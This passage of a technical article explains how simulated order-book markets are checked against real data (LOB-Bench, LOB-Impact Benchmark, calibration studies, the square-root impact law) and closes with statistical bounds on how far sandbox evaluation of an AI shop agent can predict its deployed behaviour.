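The Δ terms are the absolute gaps in tail thickness, volatility, the autocorrelation of returns and the autocorrelation of squared returns. Each weight is one divided by the sampling variance of its part of D, again estimated with a block bootstrap. The researchers tuned seven parameters separately for each of four days to minimise D. For the day of the crash, they used only the morning session.

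| Day in May 2010 | p-value | Lowest coverage ratio of any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18.3% | 0.0%, volatility |
| 4 | 41.7% | 10.0%, squared returns at lag 60 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 50.0%, returns at lag 30 |
| 6 | 61.7% | 51.7%, squared returns at lag 90 |

Gao and colleagues call the match highly remarkable. Every p-value exceeds 5 per cent, and 16 of the 36 coverage ratios exceed 90 per cent. But on 5 May more than 90 per cent of runs fell outside the range of the resampled data. They do not report the joint ratio, which Franke and Westerhoff treat as the central one. The joint ratio cannot exceed the lowest single ratio, so it was zero on 3 May and at most 10 per cent on 4 May.

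The results for 3 May also show a weakness of any summed distance, which is that small gaps on other moments can offset a complete failure on one. About 18 per cent of runs passed the test on D, although no run had a volatility inside the confidence interval.

These scores also depend on the tuning. Gao and colleagues recognise that a p-value calculated from D may make a model tuned to minimise D look better than it is, and they offer the coverage ratios as a remedy. But those ratios use the same kinds of moments from the same days. The simulator also uses a smoothed version of each day's real price as the fundamental value, which some of its traders follow. A stricter check would be to tune the simulator on one day and score it on another, or to score it on statistics left out of D.

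### Two distances between histograms

A moment reduces a distribution to one number. A simulator whose spread is always two cents has the same average spread as a market that alternates between one cent and three. LOB-Bench, an open-source benchmark, compares entire distributions instead. Nagy and colleagues designed it for generative models, which learn from recorded order flow to produce new order flow.

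A scoring function first reduces the record to a list of numbers, such as the spread after every event, the time between messages or the time until a trader cancels an order. The program then sorts the real and simulated numbers into histograms with the same bins. Each bin is 2 × IQR / ∛n wide, where n is the combined number of observations and IQR is the width of the range that holds their middle half. Finally, the program calculates a distance between the two distributions.

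LOB-Bench uses two distances, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a score can take the values 1, 2 and 3, with these shares of observations:

| Bin | Real share | Simulated share | Gap | Real cumulative share | Simulated cumulative share | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

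The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between shares, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. It is the fraction of simulated observations you would have to move to make the histograms equal, so it lies between 0 and 1. Papers on order books often call it the L1 distance.

The Wasserstein-1 distance also counts how far the observations have to move. Here a tenth of them must move two bins, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is also the sum of the absolute gaps between the cumulative shares. Two samples of equal size can be compared without bins by sorting both, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences. With ten observations per sample in the proportions above, two of the ten pairs differ by 1 and the rest are equal, so the average is again 0.2.

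If the simulator had put its misplaced tenth in bin 2 instead of bin 3, the Wasserstein-1 distance would fall to 0.1. If the tenth stayed in bin 3 but that bin stood for a value of 10, the distance would be 0.9. The total variation would be 0.1 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a slightly wrong spread from a very wrong one.

Wasserstein-1 can understate local errors. Suppose every real order in some range is for exactly 100 shares, and a simulator spreads these orders evenly over the whole numbers from 95 to 105. Ten elevenths of the simulated orders have the wrong size, so the total variation is 0.91. But Wasserstein-1 is only 2.7 shares, which is tiny if order sizes in the market vary by hundreds. LOB-Bench rescales each score to mean zero and variance one before calculating Wasserstein-1, so that it can average results for spreads in cents and waiting times in seconds. For heavy-tailed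 scores, a few extreme values can largely determine that scale.

The choice of metric can change how a model ranks. In *Painting the market*, Backhouse, Li and colleagues (2025) turned order books into images and trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to fill in the next 100 states. On Alphabet's stock, the model beat all earlier LOB-Bench entrants on Wasserstein-1 but came second on total variation. Its distributions looked like the real ones in overall shape but had too little fine detail.

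### Five generators on two stocks

Nagy and colleagues tested five models on the stocks of Alphabet (GOOG) and Intel (INTC). Alphabet's minimum price step is small relative to its price, so its order book is sparse and its spread changes often. Intel's step is relatively large and its price moves less often.

The baseline is a model from 2010 in which orders arrive at random, at rates estimated from the data. The Coletta model is a generative adversarial network, trained against a second network that learns to detect its output. RWKV-4 and RWKV-6 are language-model designs with 170 million parameters that treat order messages as text. LOBS5, with 35 million parameters, processes both the messages and the state of the book. These are the overall scores on the leaderboard that Nagy and colleagues maintain, where lower is better:

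| Model | GOOG, Wasserstein-1 | GOOG, total variation | INTC, Wasserstein-1 | INTC, total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOBS5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| RWKV-4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| RWKV-6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Coletta | 0.54 | 0.48 | Failed | Failed |

LOBS5 scores best in every column, but the ranking of the other models depends on the distance measure and the stock. On Alphabet, the baseline is second by Wasserstein-1 and fourth by total variation. The Coletta model's row is not quite comparable with the others. The model needs so much computation that it was limited to three days of training data and three days of test data from January 2019, while the other models' test data came from January 2023.

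### Conditions, drift and price responses

Both distances ignore the order of the observations, so shuffling a day's simulated spreads would destroy every pattern over time without changing the scores. LOB-Bench addresses part of this problem with conditional scores. It groups the observations by a second statistic, usually into ten buckets of equal size, and calculates the distance within each. It then averages the results, weighting each bucket by the average of its shares of the real and simulated data.

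Suppose real spreads are two cents all morning and one cent all afternoon, and a simulator reverses them. The full-day distributions are identical, so the unconditional distance is zero. Within each half-day the distributions do not overlap, so the conditional total variation is 1. On real data, a conditional comparison showed that LOBS5's spreads for Alphabet were too narrow early in the day and did not widen enough when volatility was high. A conditional score detects errors only in the dependence it was set up to test, and a failure confined to the most turbulent 1 per cent of the data has less effect on the score because it is averaged with the rest of its bucket.

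A generative model also produces each new message from its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate until the simulated market no longer resembles a real one. LOB-Bench measures this by calculating the distances separately for successive stretches of the simulation. It compares them with the 99th percentile of the distances between resampled sets of real data. Errors grew with the length of the simulation for all the models, and on most scores they grew fastest for the RWKV models. Some growth is unavoidable, because each simulation starts from a real order book whose influence fades. For the same reason, a short simulation can score well on slow-moving quantities such as the volume in the book, even if the model generated little of that volume. Backhouse and colleagues generate all 100 future states at once to avoid step-by-step accumulation, though states beyond that window remain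 untested.

Response functions measure what the price does after an event. LOB-Bench distinguishes six types of event at the best prices: market orders, limit orders and cancellations, each divided into those that move the mid-price immediately and those that do not. For event type π and a lag of l events, the response is

R<sub>π</sub>(l) = average of (p<sub>t+l</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>) × ε<sub>t</sub>,

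where p is the mid-price in ticks (minimum price steps) and ε is +1 for an event expected to push the price up and −1 for one expected to push it down. If the mid-price rises by three ticks after one market buy and falls by one tick after another, the average response is one tick. The benchmark calculates the gap between the real and simulated curves at lags from 1 to 200 and averages it over lags and event types. The average gap was 2.45 for LOBS5 and 126 for RWKV-6, whose simulated prices had drifted far from realistic values.

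These curves describe what usually follows events already in the data, including price moves that the events did not cause. Injecting a large order from outside is a harder test. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with LOB-Bench, is devoted to the market impact that emerges in generative models.

### A trained discriminator

Every score so far depends on a person choosing what to measure. LOB-Bench's discriminator is a neural network that instead learns to separate real sequences of order-book states from generated ones. For each change in the book, its input gives the change in the mid-price, the price level affected and the change in quantity. Convolutional layers extract local patterns, an attention mechanism relates distant steps, and the network outputs a probability that the sequence is real. Nagy and colleagues describe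 it as a worst-case scoring function, because training searches for the single number on which real and generated sequences differ most.

On Alphabet's stock, the discriminator had an ROC score of 0.83 against LOBS5, so given one real and one generated sequence, it assigns the real one a higher probability of being real 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Against the baseline, it separated real from generated sequences almost perfectly, scoring about 1 on both stocks.

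LOBS5's overall total variation on the same stock was only 0.14. The two figures can be compared because an ROC score of 0.83 requires a total variation of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.17), or about 0.42, between the discriminator's outputs for real and generated data. That minimum is three times the distance measured with the hand-written scores, so the generated data must differ from real data in ways that those scores mostly miss.

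The differences a discriminator finds may not matter to a trader. The exchange simulator used with LOBS5 turns some large orders into a trade plus an extra limit order, and so merges several price changes into one update. A discriminator could use this quirk to tell simulated data from real data even if the quirk had no effect on a trading strategy's results. The ROC score does not show which differences the network used. Nor would a low score show that the real and simulated sequences are indistinguishable, because a larger network or more training data might still separate them.

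### Learned summaries

Another alternative to hand-picked facts is an embedding network, a neural network that compresses a long record into a fixed-length list of numbers. Stillman, Baggott and colleagues used one to set a simulator's parameters in *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks* (2023). They ran each of two agent-based models 10,000 times with different parameters. The embedding network compressed the resulting prices and volumes, and a second network learned which parameters were likely to have produced them. Given a real trading day, the system then estimated a probability distribution over the parameters. The researchers used stylised facts only to check the result.

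Stillman and colleagues object to tuning on stylised facts because somebody must choose and weight them, and a particular day may not show them. Their real data, one day of trading in a Hong Kong futures contract, had no long memory in absolute returns and no negative correlation between returns and volatility. The tuned simulator did produce that negative correlation, so it would have scored better on a test of stylised facts for differing from the day it was meant to imitate. One day is too short to show that the market itself lacks the effect. Stillman and colleagues acknowledge that the learned summaries also have a drawback, because nobody knows what the numbers mean.

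That work used the embedding only for tuning. Bacalum, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-ID*, used the same idea to score fidelity. They trained a network called DeepLOB on the order books of five Hong Kong stocks to predict whether the mid-price would fall, stay or rise over the next 100 messages, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. They then removed its final layers, so that it converts a window of 100 successive book states, each with 40 prices and quantities, into 96 numbers. Each window becomes a point in 96 dimensions, and the score is a distance between the set of points from real data and the set from simulated data.

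Bacalum and colleagues compared two such distances. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which comes from image generation, uses only the means and covariances of the clouds. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) projects both clouds onto 256 random lines, calculates the squared Wasserstein distance along each line and averages the results.

FID compares only the means and covariances of embeddings, so it can miss other differences between distributions. An attack demonstrated this by altering real order books so that their embeddings kept nearly the right means and covariances but had a distribution of a very different shape. FID rose to 3.5 times its noise floor, while MIND rose to about 75 times its own.

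A second attack targeted the hand-written scores. Bacalum and colleagues left prices and the quantities at the best bid and ask unchanged but rearranged in time the quantities at the nine price levels behind them, so the deeper book no longer matched activity at the best prices. On the 12 LOB-Bench statistics that need no message data, the altered books scored on average 95 per cent below the noise floor, closer to the original day than a second real sample would be. The response functions did not change. On MIND, the altered books scored on average 75 per cent above the floor.

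The researchers also ranked five generators on three of the stocks over six days. The five included a zero-intelligence model, which draws every order independently, and a compound Hawkes model, in which each order makes further orders more likely for a while. They also included LOBGAN, an adversarial network, and DiffLOB, a diffusion model.

| Generator | Stylised facts matched, of 11 | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation | MIND |
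| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero intelligence | 4.56 | 1.53 | 0.62 | 26.6 |
| Compound Hawkes | 6.06 | 2.05 | 0.52 | 24.4 |
| LOBGAN | 5.67 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 18.0 |
| LOBS5 | 5.28 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 9.1 |
| DiffLOB | 7.33 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 6.0 |

The real data matched only 7.67 of the 11 stylised facts on average, so DiffLOB had almost no room left to improve on that test, although its data still differed from real market data on the distance measures. The compound Hawkes model ranked second on stylised facts but last on Wasserstein-1 distance. LOBS5 matched fewer facts than the Hawkes model but was closer to the real data on every distance measure.

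Bacalum and colleagues argue that MIND's ranking is right because it follows how much of the book's joint structure each generator can represent. This makes the ranking plausible but does not confirm it, because they had no independent measure of which generator is most useful. Neighbours in the ranking, except for LOBGAN and LOBS5, also differ by less than one standard deviation of their scores across stocks and days. Scores are comparable only between studies that use the same network and prepare the data in the same way. DeepLOB learned to predict the direction of prices, so its 96 numbers may omit features of the book that do not help with that task but matter to someone placing orders. The researchers did not run LOB-Bench's discriminator on the rearranged books, so it is unknown whether the discriminator would also have detected them.

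## Why can a simulated market pass these tests and still mislead?

Even a perfect measure of the distance between the simulated and real markets' records would miss some failures. An exchange's rules can produce a regularity whatever its traders do, and very different traders can produce the same regularity. A record of ordinary trading also may not show how the market would respond to a newcomer.

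### Regularities that random orders produce

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers. They measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total profit divided by the largest total possible. One group of programs could name any price in the permitted range. The other had a budget constraint that stopped buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. That constraint was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent.

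Suppose, for example, that two buyers value one item each at $10 and $7, and two sellers have costs of $4 and $8. The largest possible profit is $6, from a trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller. The budget constraint allows only one other outcome, in which the $10 buyer trades with the $8 seller and the $7 buyer with the $4 seller, for a total of $5. If trading continues until no permitted trade remains, random traders therefore earn at least 83 per cent of the largest possible profit. High efficiency in such a market is poor evidence that its traders are clever. The details of the rules matter too. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result and traces it to a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol.

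Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, took the idea to a real exchange. In their model, market orders arrive at random at a rate of μ shares per unit of time, and limit orders at a density of α shares per unit of price and time. Traders cancel waiting orders at a rate δ, and every order is for σ shares. The predicted average spread is

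s = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), with f(ε) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86ε<sup>3/4</sup>.

If limit orders arrive twice as densely, the spread halves. Farmer and colleagues measured the four quantities for 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange over 21 months, about six million events. The model explained 96 per cent of the variance in spreads between stocks and 76 per cent of the variance in the price diffusion rate, which measures how quickly price changes accumulate. They had built the model before they looked at the data, and the only free choice was the price range in which to measure limit orders.

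Eleven stocks is a small sample, but the result undermines the use of the spread to test simulated traders. A simulator with the right order rates will produce roughly the right spread even if its traders act entirely at random, and many modellers take those rates from real data.

Farmer and colleagues split the problem into how prices follow from a given flow of orders and why the flow is what it is. Their model addresses only the first, easier part, and they do not conclude from it that real traders are unintelligent. They see it as a benchmark for separating the effects of an exchange's rules from those of strategy. The model's prices reverse direction too often, which would give real traders an easy profit. From this failure, the researchers inferred that real orders must be positively correlated over time, with buys tending to follow buys, to cancel out the reversals. Other studies had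 found this correlation.

Not all stylised facts are mechanical, since the zero-intelligence model that Bacalum and colleagues scored matched fewer of them than real data did. A modeller can therefore run random traders on the same simulated exchange first, and credit the more elaborate traders only with the facts that the random ones fail to reproduce.

### Different traders, the same fit

Even a stylised fact that depends on the traders may not reveal which traders produced it. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) studied a published model with two kinds of trader. Slow traders either follow the recent price trend or bet that the price will return to fundamental value. Fast traders become active after large price moves and try to absorb the slow traders' orders. With 10,000 slow and 100 fast traders, the model passed the usual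 checks for heavy tails, uncorrelated returns and volatility clustering.

The researchers then tried to find the model's parameters from data, using a week of one-minute prices for the mining company Anglo American in Johannesburg. They used moment matching, with five statistics of the logarithm of the price. Four were the mean, the standard deviation, the kurtosis and the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a random walk and higher if price moves tend to continue. The last was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Ten parameters were free. Platt and Gebbie ran 20 searches with one optimisation method, a simplex search, and ten with another, a genetic algorithm. These are the best results of each:

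| | Simplex search | Genetic algorithm | Real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow traders | 9,783 | 9,668 | Unknown |
| Fast traders | 5,150 | 5,949 | Unknown |
| Response to price trend | 0.0433 | 0.0025 | Unknown |
| Response to fundamental value | 0.0068 | 0.0222 | Unknown |
| Standard deviation | 0.029–0.045 | 0.026–0.053 | 0.030 |
| Hurst exponent | 0.511–0.524 | 0.555–0.583 | 0.566 |
| Kurtosis | 2.11–2.68 | 1.90–2.63 | 1.24 |

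In the first solution, the coefficient on the price trend is six times that on fundamental value, while in the second, the coefficient on value is nine times that on the trend. These are nearly opposite accounts of how slow traders behave, yet the researchers considered both fits reasonable.

Across the 20 simplex searches, the 95 per cent interval for the average number of fast traders ran from 3,611 to 7,746. Only one parameter converged, a drift term in the random walk from which slow traders take their prices. A bad choice of drift raised the distance from the data above 20 million. Seven of the other nine parameters had erratic effects, and even their worst combinations rarely raised the distance above 5,000. Platt and Gebbie call such parameters degenerate and suspect that the model is mostly a random walk with noise added by the traders.

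The model's creators had used it to study how fast trading affects flash crashes. If the data cannot distinguish 3,600 fast traders from 7,700, a modeller who doubles their number and watches for crashes does not know which real change the experiment represents.

The study is limited to one stock and one week, and each distance calculation averaged only five simulated runs, so some of the erratic behaviour may be sampling noise. To address the objection that they had more free parameters than statistics, the researchers repeated the exercise with four parameters, and again only the drift was well determined. But none of their five statistics measures volatility clustering directly, and a richer set might have determined more of the parameters.

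In a master's dissertation, *The Calibration of Financial Agent-Based Models* (2017), Platt found the same problem in a second model. Two of its six free parameters could be estimated, but wide ranges of values for the other four fitted about equally well. In both models, the data pinned down parameters tied to the market's structure better than those describing only the traders' behaviour and incentives. Platt suspects that realistic order matching causes this degeneracy. If so, the exchange's rules hide differences between traders, as well as producing regularities without those differences.

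Bai, Balch and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models*, offer a partial answer. They accept that several settings may fit, and look for all of them. Their eligibility set contains every setting that the data do not reject. For each candidate, a neural network reduces the simulated and target records to K features, and the candidate stays in the set if no feature has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance above

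q / √N,

where N is the number of target records and q grows slowly with K. With 100,000 records and one feature, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.0043. With 100 features it rises to only about 0.0064, so a researcher can add many features without making the test much more lenient.

The researchers tried this on 17 configurations of ABIDES, the simulator used for *Get Real*. Configuration 1 supplied the target data, configurations 2 to 5 differed from it slightly, and the other 12 differed more. The researchers used five ways of extracting features. Configuration 1 passed with all five, configurations 2 and 3 each passed with one, and the remaining 14 always failed.

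Bai and colleagues then compared the 17 on three stylised facts that the procedure had not used explicitly: heavy tails, uncorrelated returns and volatility clustering. Configuration 3 was almost identical to the target on all three, and configuration 2 differed mainly in having thinner tails. Among the rejected configurations, 11 differed clearly on at least two facts. The exceptions were configuration 4, which was close on all three, and configurations 5 and 12, which differed only in volatility clustering. So these facts provide information about the traders, but a modeller who checked only tails and autocorrelation would have accepted configuration 12, whose parameters were far from the true ones.

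The task in this experiment was easier than it would be with a real market for two reasons. The target was itself an ABIDES configuration, so the correct answer was among the candidates. Each configuration also had 100,000 simulated half-hours of morning trading. A real stock has one such half-hour per trading day, so an equal sample would take about 400 years to collect.

### The square-root law

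All of these comparisons use records of undisturbed trading. A fund that wants to sell a large holding needs to know how the market would react to the sale, and for this there is a well-studied regularity. When a broker splits a large order, researchers call the pieces "child" orders and the whole a metaorder. The square-root law gives its expected effect on the price:

I(Q) = σ × Y × (Q/V)<sup>β</sup>, with β about 0.5.

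Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V the day's trading volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant, also about 0.5. If σ is 2 per cent, buying 1 per cent of the day's volume raises the price by 0.1 per cent. Buying four times as much only doubles the rise, to 0.2 per cent.

The best evidence for the exponent comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which followed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for almost eight years. It treated consecutive market orders from one account in the same direction as a single metaorder. Over 2,299 measurements, one per liquid stock in each of two periods, the exponent averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. Artificial data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error explains nearly all of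 the variation. The law is less exact for small metaorders. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that the impact of metaorders below about 0.05 per cent of volume is closer to proportional to their size, and that a double logarithm has outperformed the power law in one extensive analysis.

The usual explanation of the square-root law involves two opposing forces. Investors split their orders, so buys tend to follow buys. If each buy moved the price permanently, prices would trend and impact would grow in proportion to order size. In real markets, new limit orders refill the book after each purchase and undo part of its effect. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) concludes from a simulated order book calibrated against Tokyo data that the law needs both forces.

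Injecting a metaorder can distinguish models that look similar on simpler statistics. In *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model*, Ravagnani and Lillo (2025) fitted a random-order model to a day of trading in Tesla shares. Such models reproduce the distribution of spreads fairly well. But when the researchers injected a purchase of 100 child orders, the price rose in a straight line, by about five ticks per order, and stayed there. They then made the direction of new limit orders depend on the recent price trend. With this one change, the price rose more slowly as the purchase went on and partly fell back afterwards, as in real markets.

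In this case, a passive test would also have revealed the simpler model's flaw. The model's average price response to ordinary trades stays flat over time, whereas the response in real markets grows.

### The LOB-Impact Benchmark

Nigmatulin and colleagues released a systematic version of this experiment, the LOB-Impact Benchmark, in October 2026. They tested five neural networks that generate order messages one after another. The test data came from January 2026 and covered five stocks: AMD, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Electronic Arts (EA). The networks had trained on earlier data for every stock except EA.

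The benchmark has three phases:

- In free generation, the network continues a real stretch of trading with no interference. The researchers measure how long the direction of trades stays predictable, and whether the price nevertheless moves like a random walk.
- In the build-up phase, they inject a metaorder of 100 child orders, each the size of the stock's median market order. The network generates enough messages between them to keep the injected orders at 10 per cent of all market orders. For AMD this means about 400 messages per gap and 40,000 in total.
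- In the post-execution phase, they inject only ten child orders and then let the simulation run for ten times as long as the order took. Real impact falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two of these durations, and to about half by the tenth.

A generated price may drift even without an injected order, so the researchers run every test once with a purchase and once with a sale, and calculate the impact as I = ½(I<sub>buy</sub> − I<sub>sell</sub>). If the price would have drifted down by 20 ticks and the true impact is 50, the price changes by +30 ticks with the purchase and −70 with the sale. Taking half the difference cancels the drift and gives 50.

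Nigmatulin and colleagues repeat each build-up as a blind control to separate the network's reaction from the mechanical part of the impact. The injected orders still trade in the simulated book, but the network's inputs contain no trace of them, so it generates the same messages as it would without them. Any impact beyond that of the blind run comes from the network's response.

The researchers also tested their method of estimating the exponent. When they planted laws with known exponents in real data, the method recovered the exponents, underestimating them by at most 0.11. In 500 trials with nothing planted, it never detected a law. The table gives the main results, and all its columns except the range of exponents are for AMD.

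| | LOB-Bench Wasserstein-1 distance | Exponent | Exponents over five stocks | Y | Impact left at the end, as a share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real markets, from earlier studies | n/a | About 0.5 | n/a | About 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Historical replay | 0.096 | No law | No law | No law | No law |
| S5-120M | 0.185 | 0.66 | 0.63–0.98 | 2.2 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.237 | 0.79 | 0.69–1.05 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
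| Mamba3 | 0.144 | 0.87 | 0.81–1.15 | 7.7 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.165 | 0.93 | 0.86–1.21 | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.183 | 0.90 | 0.79–1.12 | 8.6 | 0.88 |

All five networks react to the injected order, although they were trained only to predict the next piece of a message. In each of the 25 combinations of network and stock, impact was at least three times as large as in the blind control, and in 16 it was more than ten times. But the reaction has the wrong shape and size. Every exponent is above 0.5, and on AMD the networks' Y is four to seventeen times the real value. On EA, the stock outside the training data, Y ranges from 12 to 50.

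The impact also fails to fade. On AMD, four of the five prices kept moving in the direction of the order after it had finished. GDN's fell back, but its price also drifted by 127 ticks with no order, so the researchers do not count the fall as recovery. They found no credible decay in any of the 25 combinations. An automated trader trained in such a market would have no reason to pause and let the price recover, which is a large part of the reason for splitting an order.

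Historical replay fails in a different way. It passes the free-generation phase perfectly but has no market impact. All five networks failed that phase, so a validation procedure that stopped there would rank replay above them. This passive phase detected real faults in the networks, but it could not detect that replay is incapable of responding.

Scores for passive realism also do not predict which network responds best. On AMD, S5-4k has the worst LOB-Bench distance of the five networks but the second most realistic exponent. Across all the models tested, the ranking on one LOB-Bench distance correlated with the ranking by closeness to an exponent of 0.5 at +0.54 on Alphabet and −0.71 on Microsoft.

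Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the networks' short memory. To bring a price back after an order, a network needs some record of what the price was before the order began. These networks take in the last 500 or 4,000 messages, while an AMD metaorder lasts 40,000. The versions that take in 4,000 did no better, but 4,000 is still too few to settle the question.

The real-market figures come from investors who chose when to trade, whereas the injected orders arrive at arbitrary moments. This probably doesn't explain the excess impact, because investors who correctly expect a rise buy before it, which makes the measured impact of real orders larger. A more serious limit is that the benchmark covers one month, one exchange and one rate of trading, and the exponent depends on that rate. Passing also wouldn't guarantee the same result on other stocks. The benchmark includes a version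 of Ravagnani and Lillo's trend-following model with default settings for the trend response, and that version produced no measurable law on any of the five stocks.

### Tuning on the test

Modellers who know which facts a simulator will be tested on can adjust it until it reproduces them, but its other properties may still be wrong. In Platt and Gebbie's calibration, the weights strongly favoured the mean and standard deviation. The tuned model matched both, but its kurtosis was roughly twice the real value. Had they reported only the first two, the model would have looked well validated. They recommend fitting a model to transaction data and checking stylised facts separately, to guard against "accidental agreements".

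In machine learning, the standard protection against this is to hold back some data for a final test. Bai and colleagues point out that this works less well for simulators, because people build them to study conditions nobody has observed, for which no test data exist. A match on the outputs a modeller has checked also does not guarantee a match on the others.

The same risk applies to the LOB-Impact Benchmark. Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest running the free-generation phase repeatedly during training, to guide a network towards the right balance between predictable trades and unpredictable prices. They warn that a network could instead generate trades in random directions, so that its prices would not trend even without replenishment. It would then satisfy the balance without having learned how a real order book recovers from a large order.

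Modellers can also build price impact into a simulator by hand, as Vyetrenko and colleagues did with the U-shaped daily volume. Two of the benchmark's comparison models are replays with an added formula that moves the price after each injected order and then lets it partly recover. If developers began to tune simulators to the square-root law in this way, a match with the law would prove little. They would need to test with orders not used in the tuning, such as waiting limit orders or a metaorder that makes up 30 per cent of trading instead of 10.

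## When does matching statistics guarantee matching results?

A market replay matches the historical record perfectly, but a trader's orders do not affect its prices. The same reasoning about how much a match can guarantee applies to any simulator, whether of an exchange or of a shop's customers. We start with the easiest case, an ideal comparison that uses the complete records of both the simulator and the real environment.

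Take the furniture shop's agent, and let a record contain everything about one session: the messages, the tool calls and the changes to the database. A grader gives each record a score Y between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise. Let P be the distribution of records in deployment and Q the distribution in the sandbox, with the same agent in both. Then

|E<sub>P</sub>[Y] − E<sub>Q</sub>[Y]| ≤ TV(P, Q),

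where TV is the total variation distance, the share of records you would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Changing a record alters its score by at most 1, so changing a tenth of the records moves the average by at most 0.1. No smaller limit would hold for every score. As *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) sets out, total variation is, up to a factor of two, the largest gap that any bounded function can show between two distributions.

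The bound is loose for rare failures. If the sandbox failure rate is 2 per cent and the distance is 0.1, the deployment rate could be anything from 0 to 12 per cent. Comparing agents is no easier, because each agent produces its own records and so has its own distance. With sandbox rates of 2 and 5 per cent, the bound guarantees the same order in deployment only if the two agents' distances add up to less than 0.03. The order may well be the same without that guarantee, as it was for the shop's three suppliers. The worst of the three had a failure rate of 9 per cent in the sandbox and 1.8 per cent in deployment, which implies a distance of at least 0.072.

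The bound also assumes that the same record would get the same score in both environments. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) drop this assumption. They study classifiers trained in one setting and used in another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Their first theorem shows that the error in the new setting is at most the sum of the error in the original setting, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the difference in how the two settings label the same input. The shop would need that last term if its automatic grader counted a goodwill refund as a failure and its managers did not.

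In long tasks, small errors add up. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo by chat, with instructions to build as many desk lamps as possible. They then built a simulated version of the task from the transcripts. Their version of the bound is

|J<sub>P</sub> − J<sub>Q</sub>| ≤ R<sub>max</sub> × Σ<sub>t</sub> E<sub>P</sub>[ε<sub>t</sub>],

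where J is the agent's average score, R<sub>max</sub> the highest possible score and ε<sub>t</sub> the total variation between what would happen next in reality and in the simulator. With an error of 0.01 per step, a 40-step task scored from 0 to 1 has a bound of 0.4. The average runs over the situations this agent reaches in reality, so a mistake about a district it never deals with costs nothing.

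Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors, so their bound gives no numerical guarantee. Estimating them would take a lot of data. In the first real-world trial, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, and measuring this rate alone to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 such trials.

### What a mismatch proves and a match does not

A catalogue compares statistics instead of complete records. Let s be a scoring function, or a whole list of them taken together. Then

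TV(s(P), s(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Any event that the statistics can describe, such as "more than ten messages", is also a set of complete records. The two distributions might therefore differ on at least as many events when compared on complete records as when compared on the statistics. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

A mismatch in one statistic therefore sets a minimum for the full distance. If 40 per cent of deployment sessions and 10 per cent of sandbox sessions have more than ten messages, the full distance is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error, however well everything else matches. But results can match even when the distance is large. Suppose that every order number in the sandbox begins with a 9 and no live order number does. The distance is then 1, the maximum, and the bound doesn't limit how much the results can differ. If the agent ignores order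 numbers, its results could still be identical. Chat transcripts contain many such details, so the distance between complete transcripts is probably close to 1 for most sandboxes.

Ben-David and colleagues raise the same objection to total variation, along with the problem that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a distance that considers only events that some chosen class H of classifiers can pick out:

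d<sub>H</sub>(P, Q) = 2 × max over h in H of |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|.

This distance never exceeds twice the total variation, and it can be estimated from finite samples if the class is simple enough. But the guarantee needs many records. For a class whose VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) is 10, and with 10,000 records from each environment, their formula adds a margin of about 0.41 at 95 per cent confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2.

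Their final bound uses a closely related distance and also contains a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves across the two settings. If no classifier in H does well in both, a small distance guarantees little. Calculating λ requires correct labels from the new setting, which a developer lacks before release, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that λ is small.

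A match between catalogued statistics is even weaker evidence, because two environments can agree on every catalogued statistic while having no complete record in common.

### Two matching rates and an eightfold gap

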